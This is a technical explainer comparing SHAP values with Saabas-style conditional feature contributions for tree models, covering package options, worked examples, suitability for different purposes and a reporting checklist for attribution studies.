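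Choosing which features to report by their SHAP values can miss the pair that raises the output most. Suppose feature A adds 30 points on its own, while B and C add 50 points together and nothing separately. The SHAP values are 30, 25 and 25. An analyst who had room for two features and ranked them by SHAP value would report A and either B or C, which raise the output by 30 points, instead of B and C, which raise it by 50.

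The proof concerns the worst case, and it doesn't favor CFCs, because they also reduce a prediction to one number per feature. The paper's alternative method searches directly for the best set. In tests with single decision trees on nine datasets, it clearly beat Shapley-type scores when the top features were revealed first, and was competitive when the bottom features were revealed first. However, these tests are close to what the method optimizes, and the method doesn't guarantee local accuracy.

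### What current software returns

Several packages can return either kind of attribution from the same function:

| Package | SHAP values | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | `shap_values(X)` | `shap_values(X, approximate=True)` |
| XGBoost | `pred_contribs=True` | `pred_contribs=True, approx_contribs=True` |
| Alibi | `explain(X)` | `explain(X, approximate=True)` |
| ELI5, for XGBoost models | not available from this function | default |

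SHAP's documentation identifies the approximate method as Saabas's and warns that its results may be inconsistent and that it gives lower splits too much credit. In an OR function, however, the upper split can get too much. Users should set the approximate option when they request the values. Version 0.47.0 deprecated setting it when creating the explainer, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

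XGBoost's *Prediction* documentation page mentions only "an approximate contribution method", without naming Saabas or giving a warning. The method runs on CPUs but not GPUs. When the approximate method is turned off, XGBoost now uses the algorithm from Wettenstein and colleagues. The SHAP package also uses that algorithm when it computes path-dependent values for an XGBoost model with a recent version of XGBoost.

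Alibi, Seldon's Python library, builds on the SHAP package, so its approximation option should run the same method. Seldon's *TreeSHAP* describes the result as "an approximation to shap values" and gives no warning. "Approximation" is misleading because it suggests an error that more computation would reduce. CFCs involve no random sampling, and their distance from the SHAP values depends only on the model and the case.

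This makes it easy to report CFCs as SHAP values by accident. A colleague may have turned on the approximate option to save time. The function is still called `shap_values`, the output has the same shape, and the contributions still add up to the prediction, so the package's additivity check can't detect the difference. Alibi also returns its results in a field called `shap_values`.

Model A provides a simple test. The analyst trains a single tree of depth 2 on the 100 patients and runs the existing explanation code on a patient with both symptoms. In XGBoost, this takes one boosting round, a learning rate of 1 and a penalty λ of 0. Using the earlier group with correlated symptoms (40 patients with both, 40 with neither and 10 with each symptom alone) also reveals the value function:

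| Method | Fever and Cough, 25 patients of each type | Fever and Cough, correlated group |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 20, 40 | 32, 16 |
| Path-dependent SHAP | 30, 30 | 36, 12 |
| Interventional SHAP | 30, 30 | 24, 24 |

These figures are for a tree that tests for fever first. If it tests for cough first, the two numbers in each pair swap. The interventional row uses all 100 patients as background data. A large random forest would be a poor test, since averaging over trees with different split orders could bring the CFCs close to 30 and 30.

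### Which method suits which purpose

An analyst tracing what one tree did with one case needs attributions that credit only the features tested for that case. CFCs do this, whereas SHAP values can credit a feature the tree never tested along the way. Listing the change in prediction at each split is better still, because two changes for the same feature can cancel out in its CFC.

Comparing features within a prediction requires symmetry and consistency, which SHAP values have for a given value function. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing conditional values where the correlation between features is structural. Path-dependent values are a weaker choice when features are correlated, as the unequal 36 and 12 points in the test above show.

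Consistency matters most when an analyst compares two versions of a model. If both versions use the same background rows and output scale, the change in a feature's interventional SHAP value equals its SHAP value for the difference between the models. Model B adds 10 points to Model A's risk for anyone with a cough. This raises the gap between prediction and baseline by 5 points for a patient with both symptoms:

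| Change from Model A to Model B | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | +20 | −15 |
| Interventional SHAP values | 0 | +5 |

The SHAP values correctly assign the whole change to Cough. The CFCs mostly reflect that Model B tests for cough first. Path-dependent SHAP values can have a similar problem if retraining changes the trees' layout or cover.

Even with millions of rows, a random sample is enough for a global feature ranking. A sample of 10,000 rows estimates a feature's mean absolute attribution with a standard error of 1% of the standard deviation across rows. If every row needs its own explanation, the new SHAP algorithms are usually fast enough for shallow boosted models.

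For very deep forests, it is defensible to select cases with CFCs first and then compute SHAP values only for those cases. This filter will miss some cases, because a feature can have a large SHAP value even when its CFC is zero, as the root feature does in a tree that computes exclusive or. Computing SHAP values for a random sample of the rejected cases gives an estimate of how often the filter misses one.

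A person affected by a decision should get reasons that don't depend on how the software arranged its splits. Interventional SHAP values meet this condition. The background data should match the intended comparison. For someone refused a loan, the background data might be approved applicants.

Even then, SHAP values don't show what would change the decision. In Model A, Fever gets 30 points for a patient with both symptoms, but without the fever the prediction would fall by 80. Advice on how to change a decision should come from running the model on changed inputs. Sarpong and Commey's list of common misinterpretations includes the beliefs that an attribution gives the effect of changing a feature and that it shows what causes the outcome in the real world.

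An outside auditor also has to consider deliberate manipulation. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a model discriminates on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial cases that LIME and Kernel SHAP create, so the explanations look harmless. Interventional TreeSHAP also mixes values from different cases, so the auditor has good reason to examine the model's actual decisions as well.

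### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use additive attributions, and they present it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. Its ten items are:

1. the model, its training data and the output to explain;
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling;
3. the baseline or background data;
4. the value function;
5. the way the method orders or combines features;
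6. the axioms it satisfies and those it doesn't;
7. approximation errors and random seeds;
8. a check that the attributions respond to changes in the model or data;
9. a measure of how faithful or stable they are;
10. known problems that apply to the case.

For CFCs, the sixth item should state that they satisfy local accuracy but can violate symmetry and consistency, as well as missingness if the trees repeat features. The eighth item needs adapting because the checklist's example for a boosted credit-risk model compares the attributions with those obtained under random weights, a test designed for neural networks. For trees, it is more natural to shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and check whether the attributions change, which the checklist also accepts.

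The same example uses 1,000 reference rows, but the SHAP package may not use all of them if an analyst passes that many. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* notes that the package used only 100 rows of a larger background dataset. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, SHAP has logged a message when it reduces the background data, but only at the INFO level, which Python hides by default. A report should therefore give the number of rows SHAP used.

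The checklist omits the software version, but the same code can give different results after an update. Version 0.47.0 of SHAP changed the default value function from interventional to `auto`, which chooses the interventional method only if the user supplies background data. According to SHAP, version 0.47.1 corrected wrong SHAP values for missing data in tree models used with newer versions of scikit-learn.

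For a model that detects fraud, the basic details fit in a short table. The entries below are illustrative:

| Item | If the report uses CFCs | If it uses interventional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Method | CFCs (Saabas values), one decision path per tree | SHAP values, averaged over all feature orderings |
| Value function | node values stored in the trees | unknown features filled in from background rows |
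| Output scale | log-odds of fraud | log-odds of fraud |
| Baseline | −4.6, from the root values and starting constant | −4.4, the mean output for the background rows |
| Data | trained on January to June; 5,000 random July transactions explained | the same, plus 1,000 random June transactions as background |
| Software | XGBoost version and `approx_contribs=True` | SHAP and XGBoost versions and `feature_perturbation="interventional"` |
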